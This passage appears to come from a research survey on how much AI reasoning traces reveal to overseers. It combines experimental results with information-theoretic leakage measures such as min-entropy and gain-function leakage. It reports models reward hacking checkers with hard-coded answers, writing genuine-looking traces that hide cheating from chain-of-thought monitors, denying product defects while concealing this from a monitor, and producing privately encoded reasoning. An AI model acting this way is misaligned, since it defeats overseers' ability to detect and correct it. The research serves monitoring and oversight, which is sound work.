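| Lean4 | Task + monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + information | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |

The information reward clearly reduced cheating. A repeat of the Lean4 experiment with Gemma-4-12B-IT gave a similar result. The cheating rate was 18% with the information reward and 98% with only the task and monitor rewards. The traces also became more complete. On a 0–4 scale of how much of the necessary reasoning a trace contains, the MBPP score rose from 1.7 under monitor pressure to 2.6 with the information reward.

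The monitor results are harder to interpret. On MBPP, the monitor's accuracy rose from 28% to 89%, but a monitor that never detected anything would have gone from 28% to 88%. Most of the gain could come from having fewer cheats to miss. We cannot tell from these figures whether the remaining cheats became easier to see.

Li and colleagues make this kind of comparison explicit in a different task. They asked a jury of three language models to grade a model's security analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's exact accuracy was 42%, compared with 53% for a rule that always answered "correct".

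In two of the environments, BigMath and Lean4, models trained on the task reward alone learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then exploit the checker. Traces can therefore hide cheating even if the developer never trains against a monitor.

### Less cheating or more visible cheating?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report the missing detection rates in a follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*. After ordinary training, they added a separate stage with mutual information as the only reward. Average information can rise because already informative traces become more so, so they concentrated on the least informative 75% of traces. They also penalized changes to the outputs that follow a given trace, to discourage the model from giving old phrases new private meanings.

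The experiment started with a Qwen model that cheated on 86.3% of MBPP problems. A monitor reading only its traces caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the new training, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cheats while wrongly flagging 3.9% of honest outputs. A length-matched control trained only to write longer traces reached a detection rate of just 3.9%. Rewarding average information under the same penalty raised detection to 47.7%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 13.8%.

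Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of runs to about 17%. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the fall in cheating alone would have cut the figure to about 26%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model cheating less, which the authors call replacement. A smaller part came from the model still cheating but exposing it, which they call revelation.

The traces revealed more in a second experiment, which used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to conceal this from a monitor. Training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the runs with a defect. The monitor's detection of the remaining deceptive runs rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, so the traces had become much more revealing about a fact that the model had been leaving out.

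### Copying the answer and private codes

A trace that repeats the output is highly informative about it, so training on the reward might lead models to copy the output into the trace. Anwar and colleagues looked for this copying in their first set of experiments and compared the results with those from models trained on a reward that models could not exploit this way.

| Environment | Traces containing the full output, information reward | Same, unexploitable reward | Monitor accuracy before and after deleting copied text |
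|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 88.6%, 87.1% |
| BigMath | 76% | 84% | 99.4%, 99.0% |
| Lean4 | 53% | 0% | 51.2%, 51.6% |

Copying is normal in BigMath because a derivation usually ends with its answer. In Lean4, the reward clearly increased copying. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to drafting, because the copied text typically begins just over halfway through the trace and the models sometimes revise it. Deleting the copies barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so copying does not explain the monitor's results.

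In a stress test, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only 0.9% of runs. They conclude that current models do not seem to exploit the reward, although the increase in copying suggests that a model may respond to the reward if it knows about it.

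Private codes are a more serious problem. The reward uses the model's own ability to predict its output from the trace, so it gives full credit for text that only the model can decode. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. One of five runs with the information reward produced heavily encoded traces. That run had by far the highest information estimate, but its accuracy collapsed. The other four runs produced readable or only partly obscured reasoning.

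The estimate also tracks monitor accuracy poorly once it becomes a training target. Under monitor pressure alone, the estimate and monitor accuracy fell together on MBPP and BigMath, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87 over the course of training. With the information reward, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.04.

### Measuring what bypasses the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the prompt influences the answer through the trace or around it. They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

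- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so H(O|Z) is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so the bypass I(X;O|Z) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace would change the answer.

Sufficiency, completeness and necessity do not guarantee one another. An invented justification that ends in the right option can be sufficient and complete, but it is not necessary if the model would have given the same answer without it. Reading a transcript cannot show whether a trace was necessary, because necessity depends on what would have happened with a different trace.

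Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model that predicts the answer from the trace. They use two methods for completeness and necessity. The first blocks the model's access to the prompt or to the trace while it answers, and measures how much the answer probabilities change. The second calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representation of each word, then compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's.

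They checked these measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful. The blocking measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful, and the blocking measure of completeness was unstable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. This validation is weak because it compares only two models, which a worthless measure would rank correctly half the time.

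Jia and colleagues also tried to reduce bypass in training by changing how the model learns from the reward, without changing the reward itself. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the positions of the trace's words directly affect the update to the model.

On a code-repair task, Gemma 3 models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of hard-coded answers, whichever training method was used. Their traces almost never revealed the table after ordinary training, but usually did after CoT Gradient. The information reward on MBPP instead worked mostly by reducing cheating. However, a trace counted as revealing the table if it contained the code for it. An overseer who reads the finished program would see that code anyway, so the traces mainly disclosed the table sooner.

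A similar problem affects their arithmetic test, where a trace counted as mentioning a hint if it contained the hinted number, but that number is also the model's answer whenever it follows the hint. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more convincing. They trained the model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. Ordinary training and CoT Gradient left the model about equally likely to follow the hints, but explicit acknowledgment declined during ordinary training and held steady with CoT Gradient. An overseer can learn from such an acknowledgment why the model gave its answer, which the answer alone does not show.

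Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithfulness as zero bypass, meaning that, given the trace, the answer is independent of the instruction. They fine-tune the model to keep its answer when the instruction changes and the trace does not, then block its access to the instruction while it answers. Across 12 model-dataset combinations, this improved a composite faithfulness score by an average of 37% over the strongest alternative in each.

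Most of the gain seems to come from blocking. For Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, the score was 0.165 originally, 0.217 with fine-tuning alone, 0.627 with blocking alone and 0.646 with both. A model that cannot access the question has to rely more on its trace, so blocking should raise the score almost by construction.

It is less clear that an overseer learns more from the text. Wang and colleagues point out that the model's internal states for the trace still contain information from the instruction. The model could carry a hint forward in those states without writing it down. They also warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer may produce traces that just reveal the answer, which would bring the bypass to zero but still conceal what caused the answer.

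### Dependence that the stated steps do not explain

A trace can also misrepresent how its own steps depend on each other. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a language model to map which earlier steps justify each later one. They then apply the chain rule to divide the information that a step receives from everything before it:

I(step; all earlier steps | q) = I(step; supporting steps | q) + I(step; other earlier steps | q, supporting steps),

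where q is the problem. Suppose step 5 follows logically from steps 2 and 4. If steps 1 and 3 still help to predict what the model writes at step 5, that extra dependence goes in the last term. Liu and colleagues call it unfaithful and report it as a share of the total, either for the answer alone or for the whole response.

To test the score, they gave Qwen3-30B help and told the model not to acknowledge it. The help was either the model's own earlier answer, presented as endorsed by an expert, or an outline of its earlier reasoning.

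| Dataset | Part scored | No secret help | Secret answer | Secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

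As Liu and colleagues had predicted, the secret answer mainly raised the score for the answer, and the secret outline raised the score for the whole response. The changes are mostly small, and they are only indirect evidence of the omitted fact. Every term is conditioned on q, which includes the secret help, so the score does not count information that passes straight from the help to the answer. It can detect only the help's side effects on how the steps depend on each other. If a model took its answer entirely from the secret and ignored its own trace, there would be almost no dependence for the score to divide.

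The model tended to be less certain about answers that were unfaithful by this measure, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The score had no consistent relationship with whether answers were correct, and training changed it little. On MATH, a smaller Qwen model scored 17.3% before fine-tuning and 19.8% after standard fine-tuning. It scored 19.7% with an added objective aimed at faithfulness, and 18.3% when steps that did not lead to the answer were also removed.

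### Averages over typical runs

Researchers compare models using averages of disclosure, bypass and unfaithful dependence, and the experiments examine common behaviour. Models in the planted-exploit environments often cheated in most of their runs, so even a small sample contained many omissions.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* goes furthest beyond average-case measurement, by training on the less informative traces and reporting worst cases. In the product-defect experiment, scoring each scenario by the worst of four runs lowered detection from 93.1% to 84.9%. But informativeness here means how well a trace predicts the output, and the training objective ignores how much harm an omission could do. In the evaluation's 800 runs, a behaviour that occurs independently in one run in 10,000 would have a 92% chance of never appearing.

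## Min-entropy leakage and the single guess

An overseer who must commit to one answer, such as a reviewer recording a single cause for a model's mistake, benefits from being slightly less uncertain only if that answer becomes more likely to be right. Smith proposed min-entropy leakage for this kind of reader, after using his two programs to show that mutual information is a poor guide to the chance of a correct first guess.

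### Bayes vulnerability before and after reading

Prior Bayes vulnerability is the probability that the best guess is right before the reader sees the trace:

V(S) = the largest P(s) over all hidden states s.

Posterior Bayes vulnerability is the same probability for a reader who has seen the trace, averaged over all traces:

V(S|Z) = the sum, over all traces z, of the largest P(s) × P(z | s) for that trace.

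"Vulnerability" is a security term, but an overseer wants it to be high. *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (Smith, 2011) notes that it equals one minus the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any guessing rule can achieve.

Min-entropy is log2(1 / V(S)), and min-entropy leakage is

log2(V(S|Z) / V(S)).

In the leaked answer key example, the best guess is right 80% of the time without the trace and 84% with it. The leakage is log2(0.84 / 0.80), or 0.070 bits. Full knowledge would give log2(1 / 0.80), or 0.322 bits, so 0.252 bits remain concealed.

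A channel with more hidden states shows more of the measure's behaviour. The table below uses the numbers from an example by Alvim and colleagues with three equally likely secrets and four outputs. Here the secrets are causes of a model's answer, and the outputs are kinds of trace. Each entry is the joint probability of a cause and a kind of trace.

| Cause | Straight derivation | Starts from one option | Compares all options | Mentions a hint |
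|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Own working | 1/6 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Largest entry | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The largest entries add up to 2/3. Reading the trace therefore doubles the chance of naming the right cause, from 1/3 to 2/3, so the min-entropy leakage is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is 0.72 bits for the same table, so min-entropy leakage can exceed it.

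### Why the logarithm comes last

Conditional Shannon entropy averages the entropies that remain after each trace. It would seem natural to define conditional min-entropy the same way, by taking the logarithm for each trace and then averaging. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, observed that opinion seemed to be moving towards that definition, although Smith had averaged the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

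An example from Alvim and colleagues shows why Smith's order is better. Suppose a model uses a key in one third of its runs, and those runs always produce a smooth derivation. Runs without the key produce a smooth derivation half the time and contain a false start the other half.

| Trace | Share of runs | Chance that the best guess is right | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False start | 1/3 | 1 | 0 bits |
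| Smooth derivation | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Averaging the probabilities of a correct guess before taking the logarithm gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before reading, so the leakage is zero. Averaging the two min-entropies instead gives 0.67 bits, which is more than the min-entropy before reading, log2(3/2) or 0.58 bits. That would mean reading the trace made the overseer worse off, which is impossible because an overseer can always ignore the trace.

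Alvim and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that min-entropy, unlike Shannon entropy, is not concave. When a measure of uncertainty is averaged over traces, leakage is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the measure is concave, which means that mixing two priors never gives less uncertainty than the average of the two. Bayes vulnerability measures success instead of uncertainty, so it has to be convex. It is, so averaging it over traces never makes leakage negative.

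Alvim and colleagues also consider measuring leakage by the most revealing output instead of an average. A cautious defender of secrets might use this measure, but it would be a bad choice for an overseer, because a model whose traces revealed the cause once in a million runs would get the same score as one whose traces always did.

### One try at the exact state

Min-entropy leakage is defined for a reader who must make one guess at the hidden state and scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. All errors count equally, so wrongly accusing an honest model scores the same as clearing one that cheated.

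These assumptions can hide which causes the reader misses, as the three-cause table shows. The best guess is "memorised answer" after a straight derivation and "hint in the prompt" after anything else. The reader therefore identifies every memorised answer and every hint, but never the model's own working. A different channel could spread the same number of errors evenly over the three causes and have the same leakage.

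Scoring exact matches also makes the result depend on how finely the analyst divides the states. In the leaked key example, suppose the analyst splits "did not use the key" into two equally likely kinds of honest run whose traces have the same distribution. An observer's best guess is then right 40% of the time before reading the trace and 46% after, and min-entropy leakage rises from 0.07 to 0.20 bits. Mutual information stays at 0.106 bits, because the traces don't distinguish between the two kinds.

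### When a trace leaks nothing

Min-entropy leakage is zero exactly when some single guess is the best one after every possible trace. The proof is short.

Let s* be a best guess before reading the trace, so that P(s*) = V(S). A reader who guesses s* after every trace is right with probability P(s*), because the probabilities of s* occurring with each trace add up to P(s*). The best guess after each trace is at least as good as s*, so V(S|Z) is at least V(S) and leakage is never negative. If leakage is zero, s* is still a best guess after every trace that can occur.

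Conversely, suppose some guess t is a best guess after every trace. Then V(S|Z) = P(t), which can't exceed V(S). Since V(S|Z) can't be below V(S) either, the two are equal and leakage is zero.

This condition can hold even when the trace changes the reader's probabilities. Mutual information is zero only if the trace never changes them, which means the trace and the hidden state are independent. Zero mutual information therefore implies zero min-entropy leakage, but not the reverse.

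A small change to the leaked key example affects the two measures differently. The prior odds are 4 to 1 against key use. A mention of the key is 8 times as likely when the model used it (40% against 5%), which is enough to reverse the best guess. If honest runs mention the key 12% of the time instead of 5%, a mention is only 3.3 times as likely when the model used the key. It then raises the probability of key use from 20% to 45%, so "did not use the key" remains the best guess. Min-entropy leakage falls to zero, while mutual information is still 0.054 bits, about half of what it was.

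Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a medical example in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. A cancer test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and 1 person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. "No cancer" is still the best guess whatever the result, so the test has zero min-entropy leakage.

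Guessing a property of the secret instead of the whole secret doesn't necessarily help. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) point out in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that if one value of the secret keeps a probability of at least 1/2 after every output, the output can't improve a single guess about any property the secret determines, even though the output and the secret may be dependent.

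Zero leakage to this reader is also easier to achieve than independence. In an example from *Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018), a designer must hide one of 30 unequally likely secrets under a constraint with a parameter k. The best design achieves zero min-entropy leakage when k is at least 16, but zero mutual information only when k is 30. Similarly, a model under pressure from a monitor that gives one verdict might defeat the monitor while its traces remain informative about the secret.

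*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes min-entropy leakage as measuring what an output reveals about the most likely secret, essentially disregarding the others. This seems slightly inaccurate. Leakage is positive only when some output makes another secret a better guess than the one that was most likely beforehand, so the less likely secrets matter a great deal, but only when the evidence for them is strong enough to change the best guess.

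The threshold also means that traces with zero min-entropy leakage individually can improve the overseer's guess when combined. Suppose the model either uses the key throughout a session or never does, and that the 12% figure applies. One trace doesn't improve the guess, but two independent traces raise its accuracy from 80% to about 82%, because two mentions together are 11 times as likely if the model used the key. Min-entropy leakage would be zero for each trace on its own, whereas the chain rule for mutual information would divide the total information between them.

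### Ratio or difference

The improvement from V(S) to V(S|Z) can be expressed as a ratio, whose logarithm is min-entropy leakage, or as a difference. Braun and colleagues introduced the difference as an alternative to Smith's ratio, and called the difference additive leakage and the ratio multiplicative leakage.

They proved that the choice doesn't affect which of two channels leaks more under the same prior. Both channels start from the same V(S), so either form ranks them by V(S|Z) alone. The forms can disagree once the prior varies. Braun and colleagues compared two programs that take a number from 0 to 2^k − 1:

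- The first prints the number if it is 0 or 1, and otherwise prints a random number from the rest of the range.
- The second prints the true number with probability 3/2^k, and otherwise prints a random wrong one.

Under the prior most favourable to the adversary, each program triples the chance of a correct guess. The largest possible increase in that chance is 2/3 for the first program, which occurs when the secret is equally likely to be 0, 1 or one other known number. For the second it is 2/2^k, or about 0.2 percentage points if there are 1,024 possible numbers. The programs are equally dangerous when measured by the ratio, although the second hardly ever helps the adversary.

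The last three rows of the next table use cases from Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues.

| Case | Before reading | After reading | Difference | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 1.05 | 0.07 bits |
| Three causes | 33% | 67% | 33 points | 2 | 1 bit |
| Fair guess improves | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.75 | 0.81 bits |
| Near-hopeless guess improves | 0.0001% | 30.0001% | 30 points | 300,001 | 18.2 bits |
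| Guess stays hopeless | 2^−1000 | 2^−700 | Less than 2^−700 | 2^300 | 300 bits |

Neither the difference nor the ratio is right for every row. The difference doesn't show how much more remarkable the fourth case is than the third, and the ratio makes the fifth look enormous. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak matters only if both are large. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because secrets such as passwords are hard to guess to begin with. They also give a simple argument that the difference can be at most 1 − 1/ratio. In the leaked key example that limit is 4.8 points, close to the actual difference of 4.

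The difference is usually more useful to an overseer than the ratio. There are often few hidden states of interest, so the starting probability is rarely tiny. The difference also directly measures the increase in correct verdicts, which the overseer can weigh against the effort of reading the traces. The ratio's maximum depends on the prior, and is only 1.25 when one state already has a probability of 80%, but 10 when there are ten equally likely states.

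### Accuracy uplift is the difference form

Monitoring research already uses additive min-entropy leakage under another name: the uplift δ of Anwar and colleagues. Their ideal monitor always gives the most probable verdict, so its accuracy with the prompt X and the trace Z is the average, over prompts and traces, of the largest P(y | x, z), where y is a possible value of the monitored property Y. This is posterior Bayes vulnerability. With the prompt alone, it is the average of the largest P(y | x), which is prior Bayes vulnerability for a reader who knows the prompt. The uplift is therefore

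δ = V(Y|X,Z) − V(Y|X).

Uplift is then zero exactly when each prompt has a verdict that remains a best choice whatever the trace contains.

A trace can meet this condition and still be very useful. In the MBPP coding environment, the information reward produced a 12% cheating rate. Suppose a monitor flagged half of all cheats and 7% of honest outputs there, on prompts that gave no clue about which were which. A flag would be right 49% of the time, so the most accurate policy would be to ignore the flags and always answer "not cheating". Their uplift would therefore be zero, although an overseer could use them to find half the cheating by checking about 12% of the outputs.

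The cheating rate also limits uplift. If the prompt is uninformative, uplift can't exceed 12 points when the model cheats 12% of the time. The limit is 28 points at the 72% rate that Anwar and colleagues found under monitor pressure alone. Uplift could therefore fall after training even if the traces became completely transparent. Comparisons between models should report baseline accuracy next to uplift, or express uplift as a share of its largest possible value.

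A real monitor's uplift can be negative, although an ideal monitor's cannot. For example, the monitor in the Lean4 environment did worse after training with the information reward than if it had always answered "not cheating". That shortfall reflects the monitor's mistakes and isn't evidence that the traces lacked information.

### Where a single guess suits oversight

The measure fits best when an overseer has to name which of several comparable causes produced an answer. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer and its developer wants to know whether the cause was a memorised solution, a misleading document or an arithmetic slip. If each cause has its own fix, the fixes take about the same effort, and there is time to try only one, the relevant quantity is the probability of picking the right fix.

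In a hint experiment, the experimenter could plant one of Young's six categories of hint at random, keep the runs where the model followed it, and ask a reader to name the category from the trace. If the six were equally common among those runs, a blind guess would be right one time in six. A reader who was right half the time would beat that baseline by 33 percentage points, and the leakage would be 1.6 bits. The baseline would be low and known in advance, and no answer would be far more likely than the rest, whereas "not cheating" often is when a monitor gives yes/no verdicts.

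The single-guess assumption fits less well when the overseer can check a guess and try again. In the three-cause table, every kind of trace is compatible with at most two causes, so a reader with two tries would always find the right one. Without the trace, two tries would succeed only two thirds of the time. An overseer with access to logs may well be able to check guesses this way, in which case the single-guess score of 2/3 would understate how useful the traces are.

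The problem is worst when one hidden state is far more common than the others or when some errors are more serious than others, as is typical in searches for misconduct. In the modified key example, an overseer who sees the trace mention the key assigns a 45% probability to cheating. Most overseers would then open the logs, but the single-guess reader cannot, and records "did not use the key", just as it would if the trace had never mentioned the key.

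## Gain-function leakage and the reader who must act

Min-entropy leakage assumes a reader who can only guess the most likely hidden state, but an overseer who sees a 45% chance of cheating can also open the logs. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) removes this restriction. The analyst lists the actions open to the reader and assigns each one a value for each hidden state.

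### Actions, gains and leakage

Let W be the set of actions. The gain function g is a table in which g(w, s) is the value of taking action w when the hidden state is s. Before seeing the trace, the reader can do no better than pick the action with the highest average gain. That average is the prior g-vulnerability:

V_g(S) = the largest value, over all actions w, of the sum over s of P(s) × g(w, s).

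After seeing the trace, the reader can pick a different action for each trace. The posterior g-vulnerability is

V_g(S|Z) = Σ_z max_w Σ_s P(s) × P(z | s) × g(w, s), where z ranges over all traces, w over all actions, and s over the values of S.

Multiplicative g-leakage is the ratio V_g(S|Z) / V_g(S), and the base-2 logarithm of this ratio gives the leakage in bits. Additive g-leakage is the difference V_g(S|Z) − V_g(S). The 2012 paper used the multiplicative form, and Alvim and colleagues developed the theory of the additive form in 2014.

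The difference is never negative, because a reader can always ignore the trace. It is zero exactly when one action remains a best choice after every possible trace. The proof is the same as for the single guess, with "action" in place of "guess".

### Pass, escalate or block

Suppose the overseer in the leaked key example can pass a run and accept its result, block it and discard the result, or escalate it to a reviewer, who spends two hours on the logs and always determines whether the run used the key. Passing a run that used the key leads to 12 hours of repair work, and blocking an honest run wastes 5 hours of work. These numbers are invented, like the others in the example.

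| Action | Hours lost if the model used the key | Hours lost if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12 | 0 |
| Escalate | 2 | 2 |
| Block | 0 | 5 |

To turn the losses into gains, subtract each from 12, so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 12.

Without the trace, the overseer puts the chance of key use at 20%. Passing then loses 2.4 hours on average, escalating 2 and blocking 4. The best policy is to escalate every run, so V_g(S) is 12 − 2, or 10. With the traces, the overseer can choose separately for each kind:

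| Trace | Runs | Hours lost by passing | By escalating | By blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the key | 120, of which 80 used it | 960 | 240 | 200 |
| Does not mention the key | 880, of which 120 used it | 1,440 | 1,760 | 3,800 |

The overseer should block after a mention and pass otherwise. This policy loses 1,640 hours per 1,000 runs, compared with 2,000 for escalating everything. V_g(S|Z) is therefore 10.36, the additive leakage is 0.36 hours per run, and the ratio is 1.036, or 0.05 bits. An overseer with full knowledge would lose nothing, so knowing what the trace conceals would save another 1.64 hours per run, which is 82% of the value of full knowledge.

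That share is close to the 85% and 80% found earlier from entropy and from correct answers, but only by chance. If repairs took 40 hours instead of 12, a trace that doesn't mention the key would no longer justify skipping the review, so the overseer would escalate those runs too. The traces would then help only by showing which runs to block, and the additive leakage would fall to 0.04 hours. The concealed share would rise to 98%, although the channel, the mutual information and the min-entropy leakage would all be unchanged.

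With the original costs, passing is best when the probability of key use is below 17%, blocking is best above 60%, and escalating is best in between. The traces move the overseer's probability from 20% to either 14% or 67%, just outside the middle band. Traces that only moved it within that band would have no value to this overseer. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) states the general rule that when the number of actions is finite, each action is best over a whole region of beliefs, so information that moves a belief only within its region has no value.

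Multiplying every gain by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, as Alvim and colleagues show, while adding the same number to every gain leaves the difference unchanged. If the overseer credits each run with another 88 hours of value whatever happens, the difference is still 0.36 but the ratio shrinks from 1.036 to 1.004. The added number can even vary between hidden states without affecting the difference. To calculate the difference, an overseer therefore only has to specify how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state, as in the table of hours lost.

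### Readers with other aims

For many readers, a gain function that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) call such a function binary in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*. The reader names a set of states and gains 1 if the true state is in it, and 0 otherwise. A reader with three tries names a set of three states. A reader who wants only part of the secret, or one property of it, chooses among sets that each group the states with the same value for that part or property.

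In the previous section's example, a model's answer had three equally likely causes: a memorised answer, a hint in the prompt, or the model's own working. The same example shows how much the reader's aim matters. Every row below uses the same traces.

| What the reader does | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Names the cause in one try | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Names the cause in two tries | 2/3 | 1 |
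| Says whether a hint was the cause | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Says whether the answer was the model's own work | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Names the cause, or declines for half a point | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Checks causes one by one until the right one turns up | 2 checks | 1.33 checks |

The traces double the accuracy of a reader who names the exact cause, but they don't help a reader who asks only whether the model did its own work. After every kind of trace, the memorised answer and the hint are together more likely than honest working, so this reader always answers "no". An overseer looking for shortcuts might well ask this question, and a report that the traces leak 1 bit of min-entropy would mislead them.

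For the reader who can decline, the gain function penalizes error. A wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores 1/2, so naming a cause is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to be right. The last reader in the table chooses an order in which to check the causes, and the gain is minus the number of checks. Alvim and colleagues show that additive g-leakage then equals the fall in guessing entropy, an older measure of how many guesses it takes to find a secret.

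Other readers benefit from being nearly right. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a target that is equally likely to be at any of four corners of a map. If the gain falls in proportion to the distance between the guess and the target, the best guess is the centre, where the target never is. An overseer estimating what share of a model's answers came from a leaked key could be in a similar position. If the model is equally likely to copy everything or nothing, and the penalty is the square of the error, the best estimate is 50%, which is certain to be wrong.

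This flexibility requires more computation, which is a concern for reasoning traces because their channels are very large. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that calculating g-leakage means finding the best action for each output, which can be slow for large channels.

### Equal min-entropy leakage, opposite rankings

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare two programs that have practically the same min-entropy leakage but pose quite different threats. In both, the secret is a 64-bit number and all values are equally likely. The all-or-nothing program, from Smith's paper, prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The near-miss program always prints everything except the last three bits.

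A reader with one guess succeeds about one time in eight with either program. The all-or-nothing program reveals the secret an eighth of the time and otherwise leaves the reader almost no chance of guessing it, while the near-miss program always leaves eight equally likely candidates. Before seeing any output, the reader had a 1 in 2^64 chance of guessing correctly, so each program leaks about 61 bits of min-entropy.

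With three guesses, the reader has a 3/8 chance of success with the near-miss program, but still only about 1/8 with the all-or-nothing program, because extra guesses rarely help when the output is 1. If the reader instead has one guess and can decline for half a point, the all-or-nothing program helps more. The reader guesses when that program prints the secret and declines otherwise. With the near-miss program, the reader always declines, because any guess has a 7/8 chance of being wrong.

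| Reader | All-or-nothing program | Near-miss program |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Three guesses | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| One guess, or half a point for declining | 9/16 | 1/2 |

The declining reader would score 1/2 even without any output, so the near-miss program has zero leakage for that reader. Mutual information is 61 bits for the near-miss program and about 8 bits for the all-or-nothing program, which is the right order for the three-guess reader but the wrong one for the declining reader.

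Overseers differ in the same way. An engineer who can easily test several possible causes of a failure would prefer traces that always narrow them to eight. An investigator who must be sure before accusing a contractor of planting the fault would prefer traces that identify the exact cause an eighth of the time. Which of two models conceals more therefore depends on how the overseer will use the traces, as well as on the traces themselves.

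### One password from a database of 1,000

The difference and the ratio can give different answers about which of two readers benefits more from the same output. In an example that Alvim and colleagues introduced in 2012, 1,000 users have random 10-bit passwords, so each password has 1,024 equally likely values. A program picks a user at random, then reveals that user's name and password. The table covers three adversaries with different aims.

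| What the adversary wants | Chance of success before | Chance after | Ratio | Leakage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every password | 2^−10000 | 2^−9990 | 1,024 | 10 bits | Less than 2^−9990 |
| One particular user's password | 0.098% | 0.198% | 2.02 | 1.02 bits | 0.1 points |
| Any user's password | 0.098% | 100% | 1,024 | 10 bits | 99.9 points |

The first and last rows have the same ratio, and only the difference distinguishes them. An adversary who wants the whole database still has no realistic chance of getting it, while one who wants any one account is now certain to succeed.

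Similarly, suppose a developer has 1,000 failed runs, each with one of 1,024 equally likely causes, and only one trace reveals the cause of its run. That trace is enough for a developer who needs one confirmed example to show that a fault exists, but it barely helps one who must explain every failure, even though the ratio is the same for both.

As with a single guess, choosing a ratio or a difference doesn't change how channels rank for a fixed prior and gain function. The choice matters when comparing readers or priors, as here, or when deciding whether reading is worth the effort.

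The difference is better than the ratio for deciding whether an action is worthwhile, because it is in the same units as the gains. Alvim and colleagues point out that if gains are in money, additive leakage is the expected profit from an attack before costs, which the adversary can compare with the cost of the attack. An overseer can likewise compare 0.36 hours per run with the time it takes to read a trace. To make that comparison from a ratio of 1.036, the overseer would also need the starting value. The ratio is more convenient when gains have no natural unit, provided that zero has a clear meaning, such as no chance of success.

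### The other two measures as special cases

Min-entropy leakage corresponds to the identity gain function. Each action is a guess at the hidden state, which gains 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The average gain from guessing w is therefore P(w). The best guess has an average gain of max P(s), so V_g(S) equals the Bayes vulnerability V(S). The same argument applied to each trace shows that V_g(S|Z) equals V(S|Z), and the logarithm of V(S|Z)/V(S) is min-entropy leakage.

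The uplift that Anwar and colleagues define is the additive form of this leakage. A developer who cares more about missed cheats than false alarms could therefore replace accuracy with average gain and keep the rest of their definition.

Mutual information corresponds to the forecaster with a logarithmic score, who has a larger set of actions. An action is a forecast q, and its gain is log2 q(s), where s is the true state. The average gain can be split in two:

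sum of P(s) × log2 q(s) = −H(S) − sum of P(s) × log2(P(s) / q(s)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reader's belief and the forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the belief. The best forecast is therefore the honest one, which gives V_g(S) = −H(S). Applying this to each trace gives V_g(S|Z) = −H(S|Z), so the additive leakage is

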